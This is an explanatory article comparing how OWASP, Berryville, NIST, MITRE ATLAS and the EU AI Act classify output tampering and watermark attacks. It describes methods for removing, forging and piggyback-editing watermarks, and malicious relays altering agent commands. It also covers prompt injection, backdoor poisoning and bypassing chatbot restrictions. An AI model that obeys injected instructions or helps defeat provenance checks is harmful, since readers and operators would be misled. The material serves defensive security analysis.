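# Output integrity and watermark threats in machine learning security taxonomies

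## Output integrity, watermarks and security risk lists

Output integrity in machine learning security means that nobody has altered a model's output without authorisation. The output can be a diagnosis, a fraud alert, a paragraph of text or a generated photograph. Several security organisations include threats to outputs in their published lists of machine learning risks, but they use "integrity" in different senses, and most mention watermarks (hidden signals that mark content as machine-made) only as a defence. Attackers can also remove or forge watermarks, and the organisations do not agree on where either attack belongs in the lists.

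### The path of an output

When a news site asks a language model to summarise a flood warning, the model computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The serving software, which runs the model, picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the summary is complete. The software usually adds the watermark as it picks tokens, because it can favour some over others. NIST, the United States standards agency, reports in its survey *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) that the marking code usually sits outside the model. Anyone with the source code that runs the model can therefore switch the watermark off, typically without retraining.

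The finished summary is sent over a network to the news site's application, which may shorten it before putting it on a page. A reader copies the text into a chat group, where somebody takes a screenshot. A stranger then changes the name of the river and posts the result on a social network.

Different people can change the summary at each of these steps. An intruder or insider can change it on the provider's server, and someone who can intercept the connection can change it on the network. In the application, someone with access to the site's systems can change it, as can a bug. After publication, anyone can change it. Security engineers draw such a route as a data-flow diagram and mark its trust boundaries, the lines between areas that deserve different levels of trust. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* advises that data crossing a trust boundary may need checking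 or blocking.

Once the reader has copied the text, the provider can no longer use a server, connection or password to protect it. Any evidence of where the text came from must be in the text itself, accompany it or be stored in a searchable database. "Without authority" also becomes harder to define. An editor at the news site has authority to cut a sentence, but access controls cannot determine whether a stranger in a chat group does.

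### Integrity, authenticity and STRIDE

"Integrity" was ambiguous before anyone applied it to machine learning. The *Integrity authentication* entry in NIST's security glossary covers only whether anyone has altered information without authority since it was created, transmitted or stored. NIST's *integrity* entry uses a wider definition from United States law, which covers improper modification and destruction and also "includes ensuring information non-repudiation and authenticity". The difference matters for watermarks because a stranger can write a fake flood warning and add the provider's watermark without altering anything the provider made. This violates integrity in the wide sense but not in the narrow one.

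Authenticity means that content really comes from its stated source. Attribution means tying content to a particular source. In *SoK*, a survey of watermarking research, Zhao, Gunn and colleagues (2024) require certainty that a model produced a harmful text before its owner is blamed for it. They use "detection" to mean only checking whether a watermark is present. NIST describes non-repudiation as giving the sender proof of delivery and the recipient proof of the sender's identity, so that neither can later deny having handled the information. None of these properties makes the content true, so a summary with the wrong river level can still reach the reader unaltered and with its origin proved.

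Engineers often look for threats to such properties with STRIDE, a checklist whose name is made of the initials of six threats. Packt's *Reviewing the STRIDE threat model and use cases* credits it to two Microsoft employees, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg. Adam Shostack, who helped product teams at Microsoft with threat modelling, published a chart that pairs each threat with the property it attacks. His group had previously asked developers to brainstorm, and found that they did much better with some structure. Applied to the flood summary, the pairs look like this:

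| Threat | Property under attack | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger's server answers the news site in the provider's name |
| Tampering | Integrity | Someone on the network changes "leave now" to "stay indoors" |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | The provider denies having sent the summary, and the news site has no proof |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | An outsider reads the warning before its release |
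| Denial of service | Availability | Junk requests overload the server and no summary arrives |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorization | A subscriber gains an administrator's rights and rewrites the page |

The team goes through the elements of the data-flow diagram and asks which of the six threats apply to each one. Microsoft recommends the method for beginners, who might otherwise overlook whole categories, but warns that it can miss design flaws that the team can find only by thinking like an attacker.

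### Watermarks, signed metadata and fingerprints

An output watermark is a hidden signal in the words, pixels or sound samples of generated content themselves, which a detector can recognise later. In text, the serving software might choose words from a secret list slightly more often than chance would, and the detector uses the key to the list to check for the excess. This doesn't work when the content has only one sensible form, and NIST gives the continuation of "1 + 1 =" as the extreme case. Most text watermarks can signal only that they are present, whereas images have space for a longer message such as an identifier.

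A model watermark, unlike an output watermark, helps settle who owns a model. The owner hides a signal in the model's weights (the numbers learned in training) or in its behaviour to recognise a stolen or lightly altered copy. The watermark does not show whether a photograph is genuine unless the technique also marks the model's outputs.

Metadata is information about a piece of content, such as when it was created, the tool used and later edits. Anyone can rewrite ordinary metadata. Signed metadata adds a digital signature, which the signer computes from the content and metadata using a private key. The person or software checking the content, called the verifier, uses the matching public key to confirm that neither the content nor the metadata has changed since signing. The signature shows what the signer claimed but cannot prove that the claim was right. NIST points out that a camera may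 sign a picture that its own AI has already modified. Signed metadata is also easy to lose, because social media platforms often strip metadata from shared files, and plain text pasted from one program into another generally carries none.

A content fingerprint, or hash, is a short value that software computes from a file without changing it. The provider stores this value in a database, and a verifier who later finds a copy computes the copy's hash and looks it up. A cryptographic hash changes after even the smallest edit, so the search fails for an altered copy. Perceptual hashes tolerate some cropping and compression, and technology companies already share databases of hashes to recognise known illegal images. Keeping every output on file is simpler, but Zhao and colleagues list serious drawbacks: it requires a lot of storage and coordination between companies, exposes private conversations,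 and cannot cover open-source models that people run themselves.

Watermarks and signed metadata fail under different conditions, so NIST suggests using them together. A durable watermark may survive as content moves across several platforms, and signed metadata can give more information to those who still receive it.

### Removal, forgery and piggyback edits

Watermark removal means changing marked content so that the detector no longer finds the mark. *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (Pang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which the language model Llama 2 wrote a few sentences about the mathematician Alan Turing. The ordinary version received a detection score of 0.16 and the watermarked version 5.98, where anything above 4 counts as marked by default. When the watermarked model used several secret keys, an attacker who could query it repeatedly obtained a fluent biography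 that scored only 2.40, which a verifier would have reported as having no watermark.

Other attackers need only the watermarked text, which they reword using a second model that adds no watermark. The success of this attack depends heavily on the text's length. NIST cites experiments in which repeated rewording cut detection rates to 20% for texts of about 225 words, while in practical settings paraphrasing lowered detection accuracy only slightly for texts longer than about 400 words.

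Watermark forgery, by contrast, puts the provider's mark on content that the provider never generated, such as a libellous biography of Turing written on somebody else's computer. Many researchers call this spoofing, which readers may confuse with STRIDE's broader category of that name. NIST reports that, for some text watermarks, attackers with their own unmarked model produced text that detectors attributed to another company's model 80% of the time. The usual method takes many queries because the attacker first has to estimate the watermark's pattern. Pang and colleagues describe one attack that took a million.

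A piggyback edit takes far less work. The attacker starts with one genuine watermarked output and changes its meaning while keeping the watermark detectable. In the Alan Turing example, Pang and colleagues changed his birth year from 1912 to 1950 and his death year from 1954 to 1994, made him American and replaced "chemistry" with "musicology". The detection score was still 5.98. They then had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each of many passages, and about 94% of the altered texts still scored above the detection threshold. Of the 100 they read, 92 were fluent and either wrong or opposite in meaning to the original.

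A successful removal or forgery makes the detector give the wrong answer. After a piggyback edit, the detector's answer is defensible because most of the words did come from the model, but a reader is mistaken in concluding that the model also wrote the false ones. Zhao and colleagues explain why better engineering of a single detector will not solve this. A robust detector, by definition, still recognises content after modest changes, and it cannot distinguish harmless changes from harmful ones. If "unforgeable" means that only verbatim outputs may pass, no single detector can be both robust and unforgeable. Zhao and colleagues therefore propose running two separate checks, a tolerant one for detection and an exact one for attribution.

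A digital signature would reveal the altered birth year, because any edit to the text invalidates the signature. But an attacker who only wants to hide where a text came from can make one trivial edit or delete the signed record.

### Kinds of risk list

OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security References* links to more than a dozen overviews of AI security threats. These overviews were written for different readers, which affects what we can conclude when a threat is missing from one of them.

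A top-ten list helps people who build and run systems decide which threats to address first. The best-known publisher of such lists is the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), an open community, staffed almost entirely by volunteers, that offers free guidance on secure software. OWASP (2023) gave each entry in its machine learning list a description, preventive measures, sample risk ratings and at least one example attack. The list is intended for developers, machine learning engineers, operators and application security specialists. As of July 2026, OWASP still labelled it a draft. With only ten places, the compilers have to merge some threats and omit others, so a missing threat may have ranked just below the cutoff.

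An attack taxonomy has to meet a stricter standard because researchers and standards writers use it to give every known attack a name and a place. An omission suggests that the compilers considered the threat out of scope or had not thought of it. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the United States agency for measurement and technical standards, publishes a taxonomy and terminology of attacks on machine learning. The same attack can appear under quite different headings, depending on how a document sorts threats. The Berryville Institute of Machine Learning (BIML, 2020) arranged 78 risks around a generic system with nine components, while OWASP orders the threats in its AI Exchange, a separate guide, by attack surface and by stage of the system's life.

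Security teams that want to trace or rehearse an intrusion use a catalogue of attack techniques. The main one for AI is MITRE ATLAS, maintained by the American non-profit MITRE. It groups techniques by tactic, meaning the attacker's aim at each stage. For example, csbygb's personal study notes, *OWASP ML and LLM*, list "Poison Training Data" under "Resource Development".

The threat model of a standard is much narrower. It specifies, for implementers and reviewers, which attacks a particular design should withstand and which it leaves to others. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry-led group that publishes a specification for attaching signed records of origin and editing to media files. In 2024 NIST noted that the main evaluation of C2PA was the coalition's own study of possible harms, and that some outside experts had raised concerns about the specification's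 security and complexity.

Differences of format explain only part of the disagreement over outputs, because output integrity can mean that the content, the model's behaviour or the evidence of origin stays intact. OWASP AI Exchange's *AI Security Overview* counts unwanted manipulation of a model's behaviour as a form of modification, alongside changes to data. OWASP AI Exchange's *Threats through use* describes the damage from evasion, in which an attacker crafts an input that makes a deployed model give a wrong answer about it, as a loss of "integrity of model behaviour". A fraud detector that passes a disguised payment has lost this kind of integrity, even though its verdict reaches the bank unaltered. In the Turing example, the model behaved as intended and someone changed its words afterwards. When a watermark disappears, the content may keep its full meaning, but a verifier loses the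 means of tracing it.

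## Output integrity as protection against tampering after the model has answered

Even when a model answers correctly, someone can change the answer before a doctor, a bank or another program acts on it. In its narrowest sense, output integrity means protection against this tampering. OWASP used this sense in 2023, when it listed "Output Integrity Attack" ninth in its machine learning top ten, as ML09:2023.

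### What ML09:2023 covers

The one-sentence definition describes an attacker who modifies or manipulates a model's output "in order to change its behavior" or to harm the system that uses the model. The quoted wording is loose, because altering a finished answer changes the behaviour of whoever relies on it, not the behaviour of the model. The next person to ask the same question would still get a correct answer.

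OWASP's only example is a hospital that uses a model to diagnose diseases. An attacker gains access to the output and changes it, so patients receive the wrong treatment and some may die. OWASP does not explain how the attacker gained access. The scenario's title, "Modification of patient health records", suggests that the attacker altered stored diagnoses, but an attacker could also alter a diagnosis on its way from the model to the doctor's screen. The hospital would need different defences in the two cases, since encrypting a connection does not protect a record in a database.

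OWASP's list of possible attackers includes malicious outsiders and insiders with access to the model's inputs and outputs, and third parties with the same access who might alter the data to get a result they want. In the hospital, this could be a database administrator or an outside company that passes results between departments. The sample attacker for ML01, which covers misleading inputs, needs to know about deep learning and image processing, but the ML09 entry has no such requirement. The weaknesses it lists are poor authentication and authorisation, inadequate validation of inputs and outputs, and too little monitoring and logging to notice tampering. The possible damage includes lost confidence in the model, financial loss and, where the model detects fraud or intrusions, a failure of security.

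The sample risk scores are harder to interpret. OWASP gives the hospital scenario 5 for exploitability (easy to attack) and 3 for detectability (moderately difficult to notice). In the impact column, it gives a "technical" score of 3, labelled moderate, which seems low for an attack that may kill patients. In several other entries, however, the explanation beside the technical score describes how much skill the attacker needs, and a need for moderate skill seems inconsistent with "easy" exploitability. Model poisoning, the next entry in the list, has the same scores as ML09. OWASP warns that each chart is a sample based on its scenario and that the real risk depends on the system, so a security team should not use these numbers to rank its own risks.

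Some of this roughness is to be expected in a draft. The document is release v0.3, and OWASP's project page has a notice that the draft changes frequently. The Japanese translation of the OWASP list has the same notice, the same 2023 numbering and a badge that reads "incubator". By contrast, OWASP made its AI Exchange a flagship project in March 2025.

The 2023 edition of the top ten for machine learning in general appears to be the latest. In September 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026) announced a new edition of its separate top ten for applications built on large language models. A founder of that list said the team had tested its members' expertise against thousands of real incidents.

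### The six controls

The first control OWASP recommends is cryptography, specifically digital signatures and secure hashes that let the recipient verify a result. A hash alone is much weaker than a signature because anyone can compute a hash without a private key. An attacker who can replace "pneumonia" with "bronchitis" in a patient's record can also hash the new record and replace the old hash. The hospital therefore has to keep the original hash somewhere the attacker cannot overwrite it.

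SSL and TLS, the protocols behind secure web connections, protect results as they travel from the model to the interface that displays them. They encrypt the data and detect any change made along the way, but only until the connection ends. If a model's diagnosis passes through another company's server, that server decrypts it and can send a different one over a second connection that is just as secure.

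"Input validation" belongs in a list of controls for outputs because a model's result is an input to the program that displays it. That program can reject an unknown disease code or a probability of 140%, but it can't detect that somebody has swapped one common diagnosis for another.

Tamper-evident logs of inputs and outputs mainly help investigators detect tampering after it has happened. In a common design, each log entry contains a hash of the one before it, so nobody can rewrite an old entry without breaking the chain of hashes. If the log has "pneumonia" at 09:14 and the patient's record now has "bronchitis", an investigator knows that somebody changed the diagnosis after the model gave it. This only works if the hospital logs the answer as the model produces it, because a log copied from the patient's record would contain the altered diagnosis.

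The remaining two controls are general good practice. Regular software updates close known security holes through which an attacker might reach the output. Monitoring and auditing might reveal an account that edits dozens of diagnoses at night, or a ward where pneumonia diagnoses have suddenly stopped.

Of these measures, only a signature lets the receiving program reject a plausible false diagnosis before anyone acts on it, even if the diagnosis was altered on an intermediate server. The six measures do not include watermarks, which OWASP recommends only in ML05, its entry on model theft.

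### The Berryville analysis

Three years earlier, McGraw, Figueroa and colleagues (2020) had ranked "output integrity" tenth among their top ten risks in *An Architectural Risk Analysis of Machine Learning Systems*, written for the Berryville Institute. They were concerned about an attacker who gets between a machine learning system and the world.

McGraw and colleagues' detailed list has a separate group of output risks. The first, labeled "direct," begins, "An attacker tweaks the output stream directly." They expected attackers to do this most often by getting between the output stream and its receiver. This is an old security problem, but they thought it might be worse in machine learning because people often do not understand how a model reaches its answers. People therefore use the answers with little scrutiny, which makes it easy for an attacker who changes one to hide.

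The second output risk is labeled "provenance", but the entry is about trust. People must be able to trust a system before they put it into use, and McGraw and colleagues warned that even a temporary or partial attack on its output can make that trust plummet. The label now misleads readers who know the word from watermarking or signed metadata, because McGraw and colleagues did not mention any record of where an output came from.

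McGraw and colleagues also included output tampering among their system-wide risks. Under "data integrity", they described an attacker in the middle who alters data travelling to and from a remote component, a particular danger when the parts of a system communicate over the internet. Yet when they sorted known attacks into six categories, they included manipulation of data, inputs and models but not of outputs, even though they had listed output tampering among their top ten risks. They explained that this part of the analysis mostly ignored attacks on the infrastructure around a model.

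The group of output risks also has no controls, although most other groups have some. OWASP's later entry provides them. It is unclear whether the idea came from Berryville, because the references section under ML09 is empty. The OWASP AI Exchange lists both documents among its overviews of AI security threats.

### Output tampering as a form of poisoning

The OWASP AI Exchange covers tampering with a model's output, such as altering a diagnosis in a hospital, under poisoning. Its *Runtime conventional security threats* has an entry called "direct runtime model poisoning", which mainly concerns someone altering the parameters of a live model. The entry adds that compromising the model's "input or output logic" can also change the model's behaviour or deny its service.

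To protect the parameters, the OWASP AI Exchange entry recommends access control, checksums and encrypting the storage that holds them. For inputs and outputs, it recommends conventional security measures, such as protection against a man-in-the-middle attack, in which someone secretly intercepts the traffic between two parties and can alter it. If an intruder changed "pneumonia" to "bronchitis" on the hospital's network, the attack would thus fall under model poisoning, even though the model's parameters were untouched. The machine learning top ten puts the same attack under ML09 and has a separate entry, ML10, for altering parameters.

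Combining the two threats makes some sense, because a doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis cannot tell whether somebody altered the model or the message, and the patient suffers either way. But the threats need different repairs, since reinstalling a clean copy of the model would undo the poisoning but leave the intruder on the network. "Logic" is also an odd word for what the intruder attacks, because it suggests the software that handles inputs and outputs, and a man in the middle can change the data without touching that software. The OWASP AI Exchange treats output that contains malicious code as a separate threat with its own name.

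### A signed risk score

As an example of how a signature works, suppose a bank sends each card payment to a fraud-detection service, which returns a risk score from 0 to 100. The bank blocks any payment that scores above 80. For request 5517, the model returns 91. The service writes down the request number, the time and the score in a fixed order, then signs them with its private key. The bank received the matching public key when it became a customer.

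On the way back, an attacker who controls an intermediate server changes the score from 91 to 12. The bank's software checks the signature against the request number, the time and the new score. The check fails, so the bank rejects the answer. The attacker cannot sign the false score because the private key never left the service.

If the service signed the score alone, an attacker could save a signed score of 12 from a harmless payment and attach it to a fraudulent one. Signing the request number with the score prevents this by tying each score to one request. Signing the time as well lets the bank refuse an old answer, which matters if the service restarts its numbering every morning.

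The number identifies the request but does not protect its contents. An attacker might change the payment from €9,000 to €9 before it reaches the service, which would then give the wrong payment a low score and sign that score. To prevent this, the service can also sign the details of the payment it received. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures* (2024), the standard for signing web messages, has a section on including parts of a request in the signature on a response. Heenan, in *Issue with http sig request/response binding*, reported a problem with a draft specification that tied the two messages together by including only the request's signature. Justin Richer replied that the response's signature should cover all the required parts of the request.

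The bank should also ask what kind of signature it is getting, because the IETF uses "signature" for both digital signatures and message authentication codes. Either would expose the altered score. But a message authentication code depends on a secret key that both sides share, so the bank could have produced the code itself. The code therefore would not help in a dispute over which side had invented the 12.

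In *Rewriting the Response Path*, Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a signature scheme of this kind for AI agents, programs that act on a language model's answers by running commands or editing files. To save money or get around regional restrictions, many agents reach the model through a relay, a server that forwards their requests. The relay has to decrypt the traffic to forward it, and they showed that a dishonest relay can change the model's instructions to the agent without the user noticing. They cite a survey of 428 relays in which nine inserted code into responses.

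In this scheme, the provider signs the session, the turn in the conversation, a hash of the request and a hash of the commands that the agent will carry out. A small program on the user's side checks the signature before the agent acts. In tests, the program rejected every altered response and none of 694 genuine ones. All the extra work, including encryption, took about 3 milliseconds per call, while the model typically took almost 18 seconds to answer. The best of the tested filters that looked for suspicious content caught 30% of the altered answers in one set of coding tasks and 9% in another.

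The scheme also requires the user's program to know in advance that the provider signs every answer and to treat a missing signature as a failure, because a relay can delete the signature. The program must also get the provider's public key by a route that the relay does not control. A relay can still withhold an answer, but the user will notice. In the fraud example, the bank would then have no score and would have to decide whether to hold the payment.

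Signing a whole response caused problems because honest relays sometimes reorder its fields or change its spacing, which breaks the signature. Luo and colleagues therefore put the commands into a standard form before signing them and left ordinary prose unsigned. They tested reordered fields and altered spacing, but not answers that arrive in pieces and have to be reassembled. Signing only the commands suits an agent that executes them, but it would leave a flood warning unprotected because the warning is entirely prose.

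Providers may also decline to sign anything. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) proposes a solution that works without their help. The relay runs inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that even the server's operator cannot tamper with, and the user's software checks that it is running there before trusting it. The user then has to trust the hardware and the relay's code, but not the company that runs the server.

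### Changes that the signature misses

A valid signature shows only that nobody has changed the score since the service signed it. If a dishonest employee of the fraud-detection service changes a score from 91 to 12 before it is signed, the service signs the 12 and the bank accepts it.

The service can narrow this gap by signing as close to the model as possible, but some gap usually remains. In Luo and colleagues' scheme, a gateway in front of the model signs the answer, so their check would not detect a change made between the model and the gateway. Their threat model also excludes a provider that manipulates its own model.

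Changes made after the check are easier to deal with. The hospital may verify a diagnosis when it arrives and then store it in a database that several administrators can edit. If the hospital also stores the signature and verifies it each time a doctor opens the record, an edited diagnosis will fail the check. Verifying only on arrival would miss such an edit, which is the attack that the title of OWASP's example suggests.

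Copied text is harder to protect. Even if the provider of the flood summary signs every response and the news site checks each one, the signature stays on the site's server when a reader copies the summary into a chat group. The bank would treat a missing signature as a warning, but people in the group can't, because almost everything there is unsigned.

### The case for a narrow definition

The same signature would protect a bank transfer, and the OWASP AI Exchange treats protection of inputs and outputs as a matter for conventional security. The best argument for treating tampering as a machine learning concern too is the point about scrutiny that McGraw and colleagues made in 2020. When people cannot judge an answer by reading it, they have more need of proof that it arrived unchanged. A clerk can add up an invoice and see that the total is wrong, but nobody at the bank can tell from a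 payment that its score should have been 91. The weak results of the content filters also support the view that answers are hard to judge by inspection, at least for code.

The strongest argument for the narrow definition is practical. It gives a security team an asset to protect, the output, and a boundary to watch, between the model and whatever displays or uses the result. It also comes with effective controls that the team can test. At the bank, a tester can change the score from 91 to 12 on an intermediate server and see whether the software rejects the altered score. The test has a clear result, and the tester doesn't need to know whether 91 was the right score.

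## Output integrity as correct model behaviour

A digital signature protects a fraud score on its way to the bank, but it doesn't help if a thief disguises a fraudulent payment so that the model itself returns a score of 12 instead of 91. Researchers who study attacks on models call this an integrity violation, even though nobody has altered the output.

### NIST's definition

NIST's taxonomy of attacks, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (AI 100-2 E2025; Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), treats output integrity as correct model behaviour. For predictive systems, which sort or score things, it defines an integrity violation as deliberate interference that forces the system to "misperform against its intended objectives" and make predictions that suit the attacker. Its definition for generative AI is almost identical but refers to output instead of predictions.

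The attacker's purpose matters in this definition. If a diagnosis model misreads an X-ray because of a smudge, there is no violation, because nobody interfered. If an attacker corrupts the training data so badly that the model is unreliable for every patient, Vassilev and colleagues call the result an availability breakdown, since the hospital can no longer use the model. An attacker who extracts patients' records from the model commits a privacy compromise. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add misuse enablement, in which someone bypasses the owner's restrictions, for example by persuading a chatbot to give advice it normally refuses to give.

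In their NIST taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues leave attacks on the platforms that run AI systems to traditional cybersecurity taxonomies. Their index therefore has no entry for an intruder on a hospital's network who changes a model's diagnosis from "pneumonia" to "bronchitis", although an altered diagnosis is OWASP's only example of an output integrity attack. OWASP's category covers tampering after the model has produced its output, whereas NIST's covers only what happens up to that point.

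### The attacks that NIST counts as integrity violations

Vassilev and colleagues give each attack an identifier. They list the following attacks under integrity violations, which have the identifier NISTAML.02:

| Identifier | Attack | Type of AI | What the attacker does |
|---|---|---|---|
| NISTAML.012 | Clean-label poisoning | Predictive | Adds misleading training examples without controlling their labels |
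| NISTAML.013 | Data poisoning | Generative | Plants material in the training data, for instance by buying a web domain that a dataset links to |
| NISTAML.015 | Indirect prompt injection | Generative | Hides instructions in a page or document that the model will read |
| NISTAML.018 | Prompt injection | Generative | Enters instructions that override the developer's |
| NISTAML.021 | Clean-label backdoor | Predictive | Plants a hidden trigger without changing any labels |
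| NISTAML.022 | Evasion | Predictive | Alters an input so that the model misclassifies it |
| NISTAML.023 | Backdoor poisoning | Both | Teaches the model to react to a hidden trigger |
| NISTAML.024 | Targeted poisoning | Both | Changes the model's answers to a few chosen inputs |
| NISTAML.025 | Black-box evasion | Predictive | Finds a misleading input by querying the model, without knowing how it works |
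| NISTAML.026 | Model poisoning | Predictive | Changes the model's parameters |
| NISTAML.027 | Misaligned outputs | Generative | Uses material that the model reads to make its answers untrustworthy |

Anyone who cites these identifiers should check for a newer edition. In June 2025, NIST added a note to the publication page for Vassilev and colleagues' report, acknowledging an error on the page where the index begins. The name of NISTAML.027 may confuse readers, because "misaligned" usually describes a model with the wrong aims. In the body of the report, the section with that number is about indirect prompt injection.

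In an evasion attack, the attacker usually starts with an input that the model handles correctly and looks for a small change that reverses the answer. An attacker who has a copy of the model can calculate which pixels to change. Otherwise, the attacker can submit many versions and compare the answers, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. Criminals often use simpler methods. In a study of a commercial detector for phishing pages, researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain, and the attackers had made them by methods such as cropping, masking and blurring.

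Poisoning happens earlier, at the training stage. To plant a backdoor in an image classifier, an attacker adds a small patch to some of the training images and changes their labels to a chosen class. The model learns to associate the patch with that class. If someone did this to the hospital's model, it might classify any scan with the patch as healthy and all other scans correctly, so a test on ordinary scans would not reveal the problem.

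Attackers can mislead generative models more directly, because these models receive instructions and data through the same channel. Suppose the model that summarises flood warnings reads a web page containing a hidden instruction to report that the river is falling. The summary then contains the false report, and the provider signs it. Vassilev and colleagues describe experiments in which such instructions produced incorrect summaries, inserted information chosen by the attacker or hid certain sources. A single poisoned document may be enough to mislead a model that searches a collection of documents before answering. Vassilev and colleagues also note that the victim is often the person who asked the question.

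### Watermarks and provenance in NIST's taxonomy

In the body of their report, Vassilev and colleagues discuss watermarks in one paragraph, as a way to limit the damage from direct prompting attacks. If someone gets a model to produce harmful content, a watermark could help others recognise it as machine-made when it appears online. They also suggest cleaning the training data and making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

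In the same paragraph, Vassilev and colleagues warn that no watermark is effective and robust in all circumstances. They write that researchers have developed many powerful attacks with high success rates, and that there are theoretical limits on how robust a watermark can be. None of these attacks has an identifier in the index. They appear only as weaknesses of a defence, so a security team that works through the index will not come across them.

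"Provenance" also appears in that paragraph, where it means the origin of generated content. Elsewhere in the body, it refers to the origin of what goes into a model. Vassilev and colleagues recommend mechanisms to verify the provenance and integrity of datasets, as a defence against poisoning. They also recommend provenance information for additional components in an AI supply chain, such as models and plugins from other companies. NIST covers the provenance of outputs in a separate survey of synthetic content, AI 100-4.

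Vassilev and colleagues discuss deepfakes only as a means of evasion. In the second half of 2020, the identity-checking company ID.me found that people trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently had made more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face recognition, some of them with deepfakes. These attempts depended on the system accepting the face, so a label on the video would have helped only if the system had checked for one.

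One reason for the gap may be the scope of the taxonomy, which covers attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Paraphrasing a watermarked text changes the text but not the model that generated it. Vassilev and colleagues say their taxonomy is not exhaustive, so we can't conclude that they considered watermark attacks and rejected them.

### MITRE ATLAS

MITRE revises ATLAS, its catalogue of attack techniques, several times a year. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) reports 66 techniques in version 5.0.0, from September 2025. Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained* reports 84 in version 5.1.0, released two months later, and dates version 5.4.0 to February 2026. The identifiers have been more stable than the names. For example, MITRE called technique AML.T0015 "Evade ML Model" in an older copy of the data and now calls it "Evade AI Model".

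AML.T0015 corresponds to NIST's evasion, since the attacker crafts data that a model fails to identify correctly. AML.T0031, "Erode AI Model Integrity", is a slower attack in which misleading inputs degrade a model's performance until its owners lose confidence in it. If the damage affected every user, NIST would probably call this an availability breakdown, so MITRE and NIST do not agree on what "integrity" means for a model's behaviour.

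AML.T0067, "LLM Trusted Output Components Manipulation", comes closer to provenance. The attacker uses prompts to manipulate the parts of a language model's response that make users trust it, such as links, suggested next steps and details of the documents it consulted. Citations have their own sub-technique, AML.T0067.000. If a chatbot attributes a false river level to the national weather service, it gives the reader false evidence of where the information came from. A watermark is evidence that the model wrote the response, citation included, so an answer with an invented citation could still have a genuine watermark.

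ATLAS also has an entry for making deepfakes, AML.T0088, which covers producing synthetic media that appear authentic, whether or not anybody has marked them. The defence AML.M0025 is to keep a record of a dataset's provenance, so "provenance" again refers to training data. None of these entries describes removing or forging the mark on an output.

Since version 5.0.0, MITRE ATLAS has given each technique a maturity level. One level, "Feasible", means the technique has been shown to work in a research or academic setting, so MITRE would not need evidence of a real crime to add a technique. The altered Turing biographies, and the repeated queries that weakened the watermark in one of them, would meet the "Feasible" standard.

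### Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act

Article 15(5) of the EU AI Act covers both tampering with a model's outputs and attacks on its behaviour. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to "alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities". High-risk systems include many medical devices that use AI. An intruder who exploits a security hole to rewrite a diagnosis has altered an output, and so has somebody who doctors an X-ray to mislead the model.

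The article then lists weaknesses specific to AI that providers must address where appropriate: poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, inputs designed to make a model err, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model. This list closely resembles NIST's taxonomy. It omits tampering on a network, but the general duty is wide enough to cover it.

Most attacks on watermarks fall outside Article 15 of the EU AI Act. Someone who removes the watermark from a published image alters a copy of the output without affecting the system that generated it, and image generators are not usually among the high-risk systems the article covers. Article 50 separately covers the marking of AI-generated content. However, a watermark detector might be high-risk if the police used it to judge whether a photograph was reliable evidence, because the Act lists AI systems for that purpose as high-risk.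 Article 15(5) would then require the detector to withstand inputs designed to fool it.

### The watermark detector as a classifier

If the detector is the system under attack, watermark attacks already have a place in both NIST's taxonomy and ATLAS. A detector is a classifier that labels a picture as marked or unmarked. It might compute a score s(x) for a picture x and report a watermark whenever s(x) is at least some threshold t.

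To remove the mark from x, the attacker looks for a small change d such that s(x + d) < t, and to forge a mark on an unmarked picture y, a small d such that s(y + d) ≥ t. Vassilev and colleagues describe an early evasion method in similar terms, as finding the smallest change that makes the model assign the class the attacker wants. On this argument, removal is evasion that forces a false negative, and forgery is evasion that forces a false positive. Both would come under NISTAML.022, or NISTAML.025 if the attacker can only query the detector, and under AML.T0015 in ATLAS.

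The argument applies well to many image watermarks. Developers often train two neural networks together, one to add the signal and the other to detect it, even after the image has been cropped or compressed. The detector has the same weaknesses as other image classifiers. An attacker with a copy of it can calculate which pixels to change to avoid detection. An attacker who can only use a public checking page can submit slightly different pictures and see how the score changes, and some attacks work even if the page answers only yes or no. An attacker with no access can train a substitute detector and look for pictures that evade it, since these may also evade the original.

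Watermark developers can therefore learn from the history of evasion research. Researchers repeatedly published defences that they had tested against weak attackers, and stronger attackers then broke them. Vassilev and colleagues cite a study that defeated 13 defences with attacks designed for them. Surviving ordinary cropping and compression is thus weak evidence that a watermark will survive an attacker who knows how the detector works. Defending a model by training it on adversarial examples also usually makes it less accurate on ordinary inputs. For a watermark detector, this might mean flagging more genuine photographs as machine-made.

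The argument is less convincing for text. A detector that counts words from a secret list needs no training, because the list comes from a key. Its simplicity doesn't rule out evasion, since Vassilev and colleagues trace evasion back to attacks on spam filters that used equally simple sums. But those filters learned from examples which words were suspicious. Paraphrasing is also hard to describe as a small change, since the attacker may replace nearly every word.

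### What counts as a wrong answer

Evasion normally leaves the correct answer unchanged. A stop sign with a few stickers on it is still a stop sign, so a model that classifies it as a speed limit sign is wrong. But once someone has completely removed an image's watermark, the image is unmarked. If a detector only checks for the mark, which is what Zhao and colleagues mean by "detection", then "unmarked" is the correct answer and the removal has not fooled the detector.

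Removing a watermark produces a false negative only if the detector is meant to determine whether the provider's model made the picture. Forging one produces a false positive under the same condition, because the mark is present but the model did not make the picture. Whether these attacks count as evasion therefore depends on what the detector's operator claims to test. If an attacker removes the watermark from a picture the model made, the operator can still correctly report "no watermark found" but would be wrong to report "not made by our model".

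Neither NIST's evasion entry nor MITRE's covers piggyback edits, such as the altered Turing biography, because the detector's answer is arguably correct even though it misleads the reader.

### Keys, third parties and lost metadata

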